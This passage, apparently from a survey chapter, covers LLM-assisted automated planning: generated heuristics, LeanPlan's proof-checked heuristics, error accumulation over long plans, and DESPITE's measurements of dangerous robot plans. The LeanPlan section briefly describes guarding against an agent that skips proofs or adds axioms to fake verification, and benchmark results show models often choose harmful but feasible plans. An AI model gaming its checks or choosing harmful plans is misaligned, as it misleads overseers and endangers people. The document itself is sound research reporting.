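Every plan found with R1's heuristics was valid, even though nobody proved that the heuristics were accurate. As with the learned heuristics described earlier, the heuristic only determines which state the search expands next, and the search itself checks the preconditions and the goal.

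Suppose a heuristic for the migration rates any state with an empty server A as almost finished, even if the data is gone. This steers the search toward erasing A as early as possible. But if the domain model is correct, A can't be erased until B is checked, so the search still has to copy the data and check B first. On a larger task, a misleading heuristic could make the search explore billions of useless states and run out of time.

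Completeness and optimality, by contrast, still depend on the heuristic.

### Evolving heuristics for any domain

R1's heuristic for Blocksworld can't guide a search in any other domain. In May 2026, Gestrin and Seipp presented a way for language models to write heuristics that work in any domain, as the FF heuristic does. In their evolutionary process, language models repeatedly rewrote existing heuristics in C++. Each new version had to compile and run, with up to four attempts at repair, before the system tested it on training tasks.

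The system sorted heuristics by how fast they ran and how well they guided the search, and kept the best one in each category rather than only the best overall. This preserved unusual ideas that later versions could build on. Each run took 320 rounds and cost about $16 to $33 in model calls.

The best evolved heuristic solved 368 of 720 tasks in eight domains that were not in the training set, while the strongest of 19 existing heuristics solved 352. The lead is small, and the researchers chose which evolved heuristics to highlight by their results on these same tasks. However, the strongest existing heuristic was also selected by its results on these tasks, so the comparison isn't obviously unfair.

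The winning heuristic was a variant of FF, even though the evolution started from a heuristic that gave no guidance. Gestrin and Seipp conclude that the language models had memorised FF. The variant adds a penalty when several actions in the relaxed plan change the same variable, which may signal a conflict that the original FF ignores.

The evolved heuristics keep the search sound, but they can overestimate, so they don't guarantee optimal plans.

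### LeanPlan: a heuristic with a proof

Tests can't establish that a heuristic never overestimates, because one that passes every test might still overestimate on a larger task. LeanPlan, a planner that Pereira and colleagues presented in October 2026, requires a proof instead. A language model writes both the heuristic and the proof in Lean, and Lean's built-in checker verifies the proof.

Their heuristic for Miconic, the domain in which a lift carries passengers, is a good example:

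*h* = 2*W* + *R* + *F*

*W* is the number of passengers still waiting, *R* is the number riding in the lift, and *F* is the number of different floors the lift still has to visit, not counting its current floor. A waiting passenger needs two actions, boarding and leaving, while a riding passenger only needs to leave.

Take one of the smallest tasks, in which the lift is on floor 1 and has to take one passenger from floor 2 to floor 3:

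| After | *W* | *R* | Floors still to visit | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 2 and 3 | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 |
| move to floor 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 |
| passenger boards | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| move to floor 3 | 0 | 1 | none | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |
| passenger leaves | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

The estimate is exact here. If a second passenger wants to go from floor 3 to floor 2, the heuristic gives 4 + 0 + 2 = 6, but the shortest plan has seven actions because the lift has to visit one of the floors twice. A* still returns an optimal plan despite this underestimate.

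*F* must count each floor only once. Suppose two passengers both want to go from floor 2 to floor 3. The correct estimate is 4 + 0 + 2 = 6, which is the length of the shortest plan. Counting the floors separately for each passenger would give 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, which is too high.

As explained earlier, it is enough to prove that the estimate is zero at the goal and that no action lowers it by more than the action's cost, which is always one here. Boarding moves a passenger from *W* to *R*, and leaving removes a passenger from *R*. Each lowers the estimate by one. Moving the lift reaches at most one of the floors it still needs to visit, so it also lowers the estimate by at most one. With the faulty floor count, a single move could lower the estimate by two, so the proof would fail.

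### How LeanPlan gets and checks its proofs

A coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol received the domain, a set of training tasks and a library of general proofs. It wrote a heuristic, tried to prove it admissible, ran the planner, and used the errors to revise its work. It averaged about ten versions per domain.

A separate program then rebuilt and checked everything. For example, it rejected any submission that used `sorry`, the Lean keyword for skipping a proof. It also rejected new axioms, since an agent could otherwise assume what it had to prove. A heuristic that always returns zero is easy to prove admissible but useless, so the planner using the new heuristic also had to solve at least as many training tasks as Scorpion and expand fewer states on the tasks that both solved.

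Some proofs rely on facts that PDDL doesn't enforce. For example, a Blocksworld heuristic may assume that no block has two others directly on top of it, but a badly written task file could violate this. The agent therefore also wrote checks for these assumptions, and LeanPlan doesn't use the heuristic on any task that fails them. LeanPlan also compares the domain's actions with those in the proof, so it wouldn't apply an old proof if someone had since changed an action's preconditions.

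### LeanPlan's results

Pereira and colleagues compared LeanPlan with Scorpion, with a limit of five minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. They used ten domains from the 2023 competition and three new ones that were not public before the experiment. The new domains involve aligning the wheels of a clockwork solar system, moving water between tanks, and arranging data on a quantum computer.

| Domain | Tasks | Scorpion | LeanPlan |
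|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 11 | 20 |
| Ferry | 90 | 19 | 29 |
| Miconic | 90 | 40 | 37 |
| Spanner | 90 | 30 | 72 |
| Transport | 90 | 17 | 14 |
| five other competition domains | 450 | 104 | 109 |
| **All competition domains** | **900** | **221** | **281** |
| Clockwork | 90 | 18 | 20 |
| Water tanks | 90 | 26 | 25 |
| Quantum computer | 90 | 7 | 22 |
| **All new domains** | **270** | **51** | **67** |

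Much of the lead comes from Spanner, where LeanPlan's heuristic discards states with too few spanners left. Without Spanner, LeanPlan still leads by 209 to 191 on the competition tasks, but Scorpion does better in four of the ten domains. The results on the new domains are better evidence that the agent can develop useful heuristics without relying on published ones.

The short time limit could have hurt Scorpion, which spends more time preparing before it searches. But LeanPlan solved more competition tasks in ten seconds than Scorpion did in five minutes. Among tasks with more objects than any training task in their domain, LeanPlan solved 53 and Scorpion solved 13.

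The assumption checks rejected three of the 1,170 test tasks, all about water tanks. Scorpion solved one of them. More varied training tasks might have prevented these rejections, because the heuristic has to accept every training task.

Developing each heuristic took about 70 minutes and cost about $17. After that, LeanPlan plans without calling a language model. It supports only STRIPS tasks in which every action costs the same. The researchers ran the agent only once per domain, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

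Like the other guarantees, the proof holds only within the domain model. If the model didn't require the check, LeanPlan would still return ⟨copy, erase⟩.

### Writing a program that solves every task

Some domains don't need search at all. The simple Blocksworld method described earlier, for example, would fit in a short program that solves every task in the domain. Researchers call such a program a *generalised plan*. For migrating any number of databases, a language model might write:

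```
def make_plan(databases):
    plan = []
    for db in databases:
        plan += [("copy", db), ("check", db), ("erase", db)]
    return plan
```

The program produces a plan for 50 databases as easily as for one, with no further calls to the language model. But it fails if two full servers have to swap databases, because it has no rule for moving one database to a third server first. Unlike a search planner, it can't try alternatives. A validator can reject the bad plan, but someone then has to rewrite the program.

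Katz and colleagues trace this use of language models to work by Tom Silver and colleagues in 2024. In their method, the model described a strategy in English, turned it into Python, and corrected the code after failed tests. This worked very well in some domains, but in others the strategy itself was wrong, so correcting the code didn't help. In a 2026 method by Katharina Stein and colleagues, the model writes the strategy as pseudocode (a rough outline of a program) and works through it on test tasks before writing the code. This catches many bad strategies earlier.

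For domains without a simple strategy, such as Sokoban, a heuristic and a search are a better fit, as Corrêa and colleagues point out.

### Tasks that resist formal description

One objection to having a language model propose plans for a validator is that the validator needs a domain model, which a classical planner could use to find a plan itself. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that this can take orders of magnitude less computing when the planner can handle the task. They reply that many real tasks don't fit into a planner's formal language, and that the critics checking a plan don't have to share one complete model.

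When an agent plans a trip, for example, one critic can add up the costs, another can check the opening hours, and a person can judge whether the days are too full. None of them has to know how to plan a trip. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to mission planning at NASA, where each specialist confirms that they have no objection to the plan within their own area.

On a travel-planning benchmark, the best previous method solved only 0.7% of the tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding critics and up to ten rounds of feedback raised success about sixfold, to a few per cent. The language model was more useful for building the critics, since it suggested which ones to include and wrote working code for several of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now very old, so its low score is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

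Another solution is to keep the search but drop PDDL. In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2026) describe the actions and the goal in an ordinary programming language, which can express complicated numerical limits and other rules that are hard to express in PDDL. A language model then writes a heuristic for each task, so it has to run again for every new task, unlike in the method that writes one heuristic per domain.

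The reply is convincing for many tasks. An incomplete set of critics is still useful, because each one catches some bad plans. But passing every critic is a much weaker guarantee than being valid in a complete model. For example, a trip plan can pass them all and still fail because of a visa requirement that no critic checks.

Katz and colleagues suggest mixing the methods within one task. An agent could use a program for routine work, such as logging in and fetching pages of results, and a search planner for the parts where early choices restrict later ones.

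### Choosing between them

The cheapest approach often depends on how many similar tasks there are. In the PlanBench tests described earlier, o1-preview cost about 42 cents per task. At that price, generating R1's heuristics for a domain costs less than planning two tasks directly, and developing a LeanPlan heuristic costs about as much as planning 41 tasks. Prices have since changed, and these figures exclude the processor time for testing heuristics, but a company that plans thousands of similar tasks can save a lot by using heuristics.

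Jendrik Seipp, who worked on several of these systems, made a similar case in a talk at the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026), part of ICAPS, a leading conference on automated planning. He said that having language models build parts of planners is usually faster, cheaper and "far less energy-hungry" than having them write the plans.

| | Classical planner | Learned planner | Combination |
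|---|---|---|---|
| **Available model** | needs a complete domain model | can work from a description in words | needs a domain model, search code or critics |
| **Need for guarantees** | valid plans, and optimal ones with a suitable search | none | valid plans with a sound search or validator; optimal ones with a proved heuristic |
| **Number of similar tasks** | suits any number once the model exists | best for a few varied tasks | heuristics and programs suit many tasks; proposing and checking plans suits a few |
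| **Computing cost** | often seconds on one processor core, but some tasks exhaust time or memory | a call to a large model for every task | a one-off cost for heuristics and programs; repeated calls for proposing plans |
| **Expected novelty** | handles new tasks, but new rules require a new model | adapts most easily to new rules, but may make mistakes | new rules may require new code, heuristics or proofs |

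For a single database migration, it would make sense for a language model to propose a plan and a person to check it. A company that moves databases every day should write a domain model and use a classical planner, adding a generated heuristic only if the search becomes too slow. If every server has its own undocumented rules, a language model with a validator for the known rules may be the only practical choice, and a person should then approve any step that erases data.

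## How errors accumulate over a long plan

An agent with a correct domain model and a valid plan can still fail by making a mistake while carrying out the plan, such as copying the wrong database or mistyping a server's name. Over hundreds of steps, a small chance of a mistake at each step becomes a large chance of at least one.

### The basic model

Let *p* be the *step accuracy*, the probability that the agent carries out a single step correctly. Suppose that *p* is the same at every step, that errors are independent of each other, and that one error ruins the whole task. Two steps then succeed with probability *p* · *p*, and *n* steps with probability

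*pⁿ*

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. Moving 50 databases takes 150 steps if each move consists of a copy, a check and an erase step, and the agent has a 22% chance of completing all 150 without an error.

To find the longest task that the agent can complete with success rate *s*, set *pⁿ* = *s* and take logarithms:

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

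| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, the number of steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles that number. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests of short tasks can therefore hide a lot of progress. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny improvement on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long.

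Assuming that one error ruins the task is often too pessimistic, because an agent can catch and correct some of its errors. Suppose a check catches nine errors in ten, and the agent can repeat any step that fails the check. With a step accuracy of 99%, only about one step in 1,000 then ends in an uncaught error, and the plan length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success rises from 69 steps to almost 690. This works only for errors the agent can undo, so a check doesn't help if it runs after the agent has erased the wrong server.

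### Accuracy that holds up and then falls

The assumption of independent errors can also make long tasks look too easy. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) gave three reasoning models from 2025 repetitive tasks such as reversing lists and adding long numbers. *pⁿ* fitted the results poorly. Accuracy tended to stay close to 100% up to a certain length and then drop.

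Their explanation is that small inaccuracies in how the model attends to earlier text add up, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. This leads to a formula with two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of different directions in which the model can go wrong. With two such directions, the formula for a task of length *c* simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

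If *r* is set so that this curve also reaches 50% at 69 steps, the two models compare as follows:

| Steps | Independent errors, *p* = 0.99 | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 79% | 99.8% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 207 | 12% | 7% |
| 690 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Suppose the second curve is right and someone tests the agent only on 23-step tasks, where it succeeds 99.8% of the time. Applying the basic model to that score would give a 50% length of about 8,000 steps, when the true figure is 69. Testing an agent on long tasks is therefore the only safe way to learn how well it does on them.

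Raju and Netrapalli's formula fitted most of their data well across 200,000 prompts and eight kinds of task, but it failed completely on one kind. The tasks all consist of long runs of similar symbols, so the errors of an agent that uses tools may follow a different curve.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Step accuracy can also change during a task. Suppose an agent's error rate is 0.1% on the first step, 0.2% on the second, 0.3% on the third and so on. Its chance of success falls below 50% at step 37, compared with step 693 if the rate had stayed at 0.1%.

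Sinha and colleagues tested whether this happens when a language model has nothing to plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the words served as the plan and the dictionary as the knowledge, the model could only make errors in execution.

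The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy were the same on every turn, that would mean about 95% per turn, well below its accuracy on the first turn.

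Accuracy could decline because the text the model has to read keeps growing, or because that text contains more and more of the model's own mistakes. The researchers separated these effects by rewriting the history before turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Inserting wrong answers lowered accuracy further, and the more they inserted, the more it fell. They call this *self-conditioning*. A language model learns to continue text in a way that fits what came before, so a history of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

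Larger models mostly overcame the problem of length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained mistakes.

The Qwen3 reasoning models did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for a correct answer, whatever came before. The second is that these models work out each turn without using their earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped ordinary models, which fits the second reason. Asking the models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

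Reasoning also let models carry out more steps in one response. Even the largest models couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once without it. Using reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every step has the same independent chance of error, GPT-5's figure corresponds to one error in about 10,000 steps. These models are now old, so the limits have surely changed, but the experiment is still good evidence that a model can fail on a long task without having planned it badly.

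### One call per step, and a vote

If a model's own history causes errors, one remedy is to remove that history. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) presents MAKER, a system that makes a separate call to a language model for every step and has several calls vote on the answer.

They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks has 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks but failed almost every time with more disks. With a step accuracy of 99%, the chance of completing the 20-disk solution without an error is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷.

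For each move, MAKER does the following:

1. It sends the model the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asks for one move and the position that results.
2. It throws away any answer that has the wrong format or is too long.
3. It repeats this until one answer has *k* more votes than any other.
4. It passes the winning position on to the next step.

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead, and this one is less likely by a factor of ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*. The same factor applies to every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

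1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle. For *p* = 0.99:

| Lead required, *k* | Chance of a wrong step | Chance of solving 20 disks | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically none | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically none | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

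One extra vote per step changes the system from probably failing to almost certainly succeeding. In general, the vote lead an answer needs to win grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs just a few more votes per step.

For the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write long reasoning before it answers. It made roughly one error per 1,000 steps, so a lead of three votes was enough. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. More advanced reasoning models were not needed and would have cost thousands of dollars more.

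The votes were nearly independent. In a trial, the model attempted each of 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice and never got the same step wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced these shared errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused.

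The researchers wrote the strategy into every prompt, so the run tested execution, not planning. The model only had to apply a known rule to the current position, which a short ordinary program could also do, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the puzzle because it makes long execution easy to measure, and it works well for that. But its steps are unusually uniform, and the voting formula depends on that uniformity.

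### When the votes agree on a mistake

The formula requires *p* to be above 50% at every step, which is a much stronger condition than a high average. If a model gets a particular step right only 40% of the time, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The right answer wins 23% of the time when the vote requires a lead of three, and less than 2% of the time when it requires a lead of ten.

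*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, *n* red pieces and *n* blue pieces sit in a row with an empty cell between them, and the two colours have to swap sides by sliding and jumping forwards. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for *n* = 13, far fewer than a million. The researchers again supplied the strategy.

The models got most steps right nearly every time, but on a few steps o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time. When o4-mini failed, it had usually chosen the right move but written down the resulting board incorrectly, for example by leaving out one piece from a long row of the same colour. The next call received only that board, with no history to show that a piece was missing, so the system couldn't recover.

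LEAD, the paper's namesake method, restores a little context where the model seems uncertain. It first gets several separate answers from the model for the current step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes out eight-step sequences, starting from both the current position and the one before it. LEAD rejects any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then chooses the current step by a vote among the rest.

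Looking ahead helps because a step can be hard to solve first but easy in the middle of a sequence. For *n* = 15, GPT-5.2 solved its hardest step 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one step earlier, and 100% when it started two steps earlier.

The table shows the share of puzzles that each method solved without an error. The voting requires a lead of three votes, as in MAKER's run, but leaves out the rule for discarding suspicious answers.

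| Model | *n* | Moves | One call per step | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
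| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

GPT-5.2's results with voting do not fit the basic model well. As the puzzle grows, the score goes from 20% to 100% to 0% to 96% to 0%, whereas it would fall steadily if only length mattered. GPT-5.2's success at each size depends on whether the puzzle contains a step that it consistently gets wrong.

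LEAD isn't always the better choice. Voting did better for Qwen3-235B at *n* = 14, and it uses far fewer tokens. At *n* = 13, o4-mini used about 1.5 million tokens per puzzle with voting and 7 million with LEAD. LEAD can also miss a hard step if all the first answers make the same mistake. To make this unlikely on the largest puzzles, the researchers had to raise the number of first answers to 70, and GPT-5.2 then used 21 times as many tokens as with voting.

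Different models had trouble with mostly different steps, so mixing models in the vote might also work. Pushkin and Abbé also suspect that numbering the pieces would remove many of the errors, since the models mainly lose count of identical ones. They didn't test either idea, but numbering the pieces would be the easiest fix if it works.

LEAD's results are compatible with those of Sinha and colleagues, who found that removing the history helps, because their experiments varied whether the history was correct. A history full of errors lowers accuracy, but a short, correct one can help the model complete a hard step. LEAD's filter is designed to keep only short, correct history.

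### Time horizons

Most work, unlike a puzzle, has no obvious steps to count, so fixing a bug could be one step or fifty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time that people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR has skilled professionals attempt tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the times that it can't measure. It runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures.

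The newest figures come from a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. In January, using an earlier set of tasks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours and 20 minutes.

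Under the basic model, the horizon doubles each time the per-step error rate halves, so horizons can keep growing exponentially while the gains in step accuracy become too small to notice.

A company can't necessarily rely on an agent with a one-week horizon for a week's work. If errors occurred at a constant rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. The 99% figure is only an illustration. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

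Errors also don't occur at a constant rate. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern looks much more like the one in Checkers Jumping than like independent errors. Running the agent again can help with the mixed third but not with the tasks it always fails.

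METR also warns that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish much faster than people. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an employee who knows the system would often need less time. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, moving 50 unrelated databases is a short task. An agent with 99% step accuracy would move all 50 correctly only 22% of the time, but it would fail on just one or two on average, and the company could redo those if the originals still existed.

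Estimates of the longest time horizons are the least certain. In January, METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In May, it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added much longer tasks, but the report's full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure", referring to capabilities.

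Choices in the analysis also affect horizon estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) described how correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler calculated that systematic errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the speed of progress is more certain than any single model's horizon.

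Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't require the same gain in ability at every length, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

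Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check. The November update included some that don't, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful. A long plan with many steps that a program can't check may fail well before METR's time horizon suggests.

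### How finely to split a task

An agent's designer should split a task only until a vote or a check can correct the errors in each piece, because splitting it further removes context that the model may need.

MAKER's cost formula gives a rough upper limit on the size of a piece. If one call carries out *m* steps, a vote is useful only if the rest of the sequence is right too, which multiplies the cost by about 1/*p*^(*m* − 1):

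| Steps per call | Extra cost, *p* = 0.99 | Extra cost, *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 2.7 times the cost | 10% |
| 1,000 | 23,000 times the cost | 2.7 times the cost |

With one error in 100 steps, ten-step pieces take little more computation than single steps, and with one error in 1,000, so do hundred-step pieces. Meyerson and colleagues split the task into single steps, but by their formula a model this accurate doesn't need pieces that small. The formula ignores that every call has to repeat the instructions, which favours larger pieces, and that accuracy may fall as a response gets longer, which favours smaller ones.

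The lower limit depends on the hardest step, so average accuracy is the wrong measure. Before a long run, the designer can try each kind of step about 50 times and look for repeated wrong answers. If the same wrong answer appears more than half the time, voting won't help. The designer can instead combine that step with the ones before it, describe the state more clearly, use a different model, or replace the step with ordinary code, which is the best choice when the step follows a fixed rule.

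For the migration, copying and checking one database is a sensible piece because it is short and a program can test whether it has reached its end state. Erasing should be a separate piece, and voting isn't enough to protect it. Suppose two servers have similar names and the model picks the wrong one 60% of the time. With a required lead of three votes, voting picks the wrong server 77% of the time. A program can look up which server holds the checked copy without relying on the model's judgment, so it can stop a mistaken erase command before it runs.

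## Checking a plan for harm before it runs

An agent can carry out a valid plan without a single mistake and still do harm. Zhang, Qu and colleagues give an example in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026). A household robot is holding a knife, and someone tells it to put the knife down while a child is near the table. Some possible plans are:

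| Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|
| go to the table, put the knife in the drawer | can't run, because the drawer is closed |
| go to the table, open the drawer, close the drawer | runs, but the robot is still holding the knife |
| go to the table, put the knife on the table | reaches the goal, but the child can reach the knife |
| go to the table, open the drawer, put the knife in, close the drawer | reaches the goal safely |

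The last two plans are both *feasible*, meaning valid. A feasible plan is *safe* if it also causes none of the specified harms. An ordinary validator checks only the preconditions and the goal, so it rejects the first two plans but accepts the one that leaves the knife on the table.

A plan can fail in several ways at once, so a checker needs a rule for which failure to report. In *SLoSa*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to plan for robots and used a verifier that tests preconditions, then harm, then the goal, and reports only the first failure it finds. A plan that runs, does harm and misses the goal therefore counts as harmful, whereas Zhang and colleagues count it as infeasible. Under either rule, a plan that does harm in step 2 and can't run step 5 doesn't count as harmful, although a real robot would already have done the harm by the time it reached step 5.

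### Writing a harm as an effect

Putting a knife on a table is dangerous only in some situations. PDDL can express this with a *conditional effect*, which happens only if a certain fact holds when the action runs:

```
(:action place-on-table
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (at-table) (holding knife))
  :effect (and (put-down knife)
               (not (holding knife))
               (when (child-near table)
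                     (increase (danger) 1))))
```

The danger count starts at 0, and a plan is safe if it is feasible and the count is still 0 at the end. If a child is near the table, the short plan ends with a count of 1 and the drawer plan ends with 0. If no child is there, both plans end with 0, so the robot can still use the table.

Counting dangers also catches harm that doesn't show in the final state. If the robot puts the knife on the table and moves it to the drawer a minute later, the knife ends up in a safe place, but the count is still 1. Designers can also raise the limit above zero to allow a few minor dangers, or let an action such as mopping up a spill lower the count.

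### Dangers that nobody mentions

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 tasks released in April 2026. The tasks come from sources such as household robot benchmarks, records of injuries from US emergency departments, and a database of social norms. A language model turned these sources into planning tasks, and planning programs confirmed that each had both a safe plan and a dangerous one. People then reviewed the tasks and rejected about a third. A typical task takes about five actions, and its safe plan is one action longer than its dangerous one.

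Each task has two versions. The language model receives the basic version, which contains facts such as "child near table" but doesn't identify any action as dangerous. The validator uses the other version, which includes the danger effects. The model can therefore avoid the danger only by inferring that a child might pick up a knife.

The researchers tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks:

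| Model | Feasible | Feasible and safe | Feasible but dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.5% | 81.0% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.6% | 71.3% | 28.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 44.8% | 48.2% |

Gemini's share of dangerous plans is 28.3% in the table and the paper's abstract, but 28.7% in the paper's results section. The higher figure seems to include the 0.4% of plans that weren't feasible. GPT-5 ran at its highest reasoning setting and Claude without extended reasoning, so the table isn't a fair comparison of the companies' best systems. It does show that a model can be almost perfect at reaching goals and still choose a dangerous plan in more than a quarter of tasks.

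Weaker models rarely produce a plan that works, so their safe rate reveals little about whether they try to avoid danger. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured *danger avoidance* separately. (They call it "safety intention".) The validator pretends that every action's preconditions hold, runs the whole plan, and checks whether it triggers a danger. They found that

safe rate ≈ feasibility × danger avoidance

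Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided danger in 50.3% of its plans, so the formula predicts a safe rate of 0.930 × 0.503 = 46.8%. The measured rate was 44.8%.

The formula is less accurate for models of moderate ability. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, it predicts 25.1%, but the measured rate was 16.8%. The formula assumes that working plans avoid danger as often as failing ones. That may be too optimistic because the safe plan is usually longer, which gives a weaker model more chances to get a step wrong.

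Among the 18 open models, which ranged from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, feasibility rose from 0.4% to 99.3%, while danger avoidance stayed between 38% and 57%. Models ten times larger scored about 27 percentage points higher on feasibility but less than 5 points higher on danger avoidance. Larger open models produced more safe plans mainly because more of their plans worked.

Reasoning didn't reliably fix this either. Turning it on for DeepSeek-V3.2 raised feasibility from 51.4% to 99.3%, but danger avoidance only from 46.4% to 56.9%. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did much better on danger avoidance, at 71% to 81%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training methods explain the difference, but the companies behind these models don't publish enough detail to check.

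Social harms were harder to avoid than physical ones. GPT-5 planned safely in 86.9% of the tasks with physical dangers and 63.5% of those with social dangers, such as invading someone's privacy or interrupting a church service. Irrelevant information also made the models less safe. When up to 64 unnecessary actions were added to the descriptions of 50 tasks, almost all of GPT-5-mini's plans were still feasible, but the share of tasks it planned safely fell by 22.9 percentage points.

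Some of the benchmark's judgements are debatable. For a task in which a robot cleans a television, it labels pouring the cleaning fluid onto a rag as dangerous and spraying it directly onto the screen as safe, which is the opposite of common advice. The models also score lower on the selected hard tasks than they would on the full set, and all 23 models date from 2025 or earlier. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the large gap between feasibility and safety.

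### From single actions to long plans

A robot has many more opportunities to do harm when making dinner than when putting down a knife. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in October, tests whether models that recognise dangerous actions also avoid them in long plans.

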